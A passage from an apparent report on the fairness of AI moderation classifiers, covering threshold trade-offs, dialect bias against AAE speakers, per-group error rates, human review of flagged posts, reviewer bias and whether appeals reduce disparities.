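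| Attacks missed | 20 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

With the higher threshold, 54 more harmless posts stay up, but so do 25 more attacks on gay people. Many of the people whose posts stay up will also see the attacks. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does. If the forum had ten attacks instead of 100, the same change would still keep 54 more harmless posts up but would miss only two or three more attacks.

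The forum might apply the higher threshold only to posts about gay people. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the moderator wrongly flags 4% of other harmless posts and catches 80% of other violations. The higher threshold would then equalise the false positive rates at 4%, but it would create a gap in detection, because the moderator would catch only 55% of attacks on gay people. To close both gaps, the moderator has to get better at telling harmless posts from attacks, and changing the threshold can't achieve that.

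*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) proposes making closed models fairer across groups by adjusting their outputs, which avoids retraining. For dialect, any such adjustment requires an AAE detector, and existing ones make many mistakes. Abusers could also imitate the dialect to get a more lenient threshold.

Setting a threshold to limit false flags can make a guard miss most harmful texts. Na set each guard's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of harmful texts, and GuardReasoner caught only 10.1%. GuardReasoner's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to separate doubtful cases from clear ones.

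A guard that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts overall can have a much higher error rate for one dialect. If a tenth of the harmless posts are in AAE, the guard could wrongly flag 5.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest and still meet the 1% target. Operators need to check the rate for each group after they choose a threshold.

Thresholds can also vary with the action they trigger. A forum might automatically remove only posts that score above 0.95 and send those that score between 0.5 and 0.95 to a person. It would then remove fewer harmless posts without anyone reading them and let fewer attacks through, but it would need enough reviewers.

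### Human review and appeals

In the SafePhi paper, Machlovi and colleagues recommend using AI as a first filter and sending borderline cases to people from varied backgrounds. Their decisions would then help retrain the model, and moderators from marginalised communities would advise on local slurs and sensitivities. The team didn't test the proposal.

The disinformation detectors described earlier were usually confident when they wrongly flagged dialect. If moderators behave similarly, a system that sends only uncertain cases to people would miss most of its mistakes on dialect. A person could easily correct some errors. For example, Hu reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a post that described coming out to one's parents as both hard and freeing. To find such cases, a platform should also send reviewers a random sample of confident flags.

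Reviewers have biases too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Such reviewers would increase both wrongful flags of AAE and missed anti-Black language. Recruiting AAE speakers as reviewers should help, and telling other reviewers a post's likely dialect might too.

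Showing reviewers the model's explanation could save time, and Na considers readable explanations useful for audits. But if the model decides first and explains afterwards, a fluent explanation might persuade a reviewer to uphold a wrong decision. Asking reviewers to decide before they read the explanation would reduce that risk.

Appeals can restore wrongly removed posts, as in the drag performers' cases at Meta, but they don't necessarily reduce the disparity. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 10% of one group's harmless posts and 4% of everyone else's. If half of the affected users appeal and all of them win, the rates fall to 5% and 2%, so the first group still loses posts at 2.5 times the rate of everyone else. If only 30% of the first group appeal, perhaps because they expect to lose, its rate falls to 7% and the ratio rises to 3.5. A platform would have to record appeals and outcomes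 by group to detect this, and it often doesn't know which group a user belongs to.
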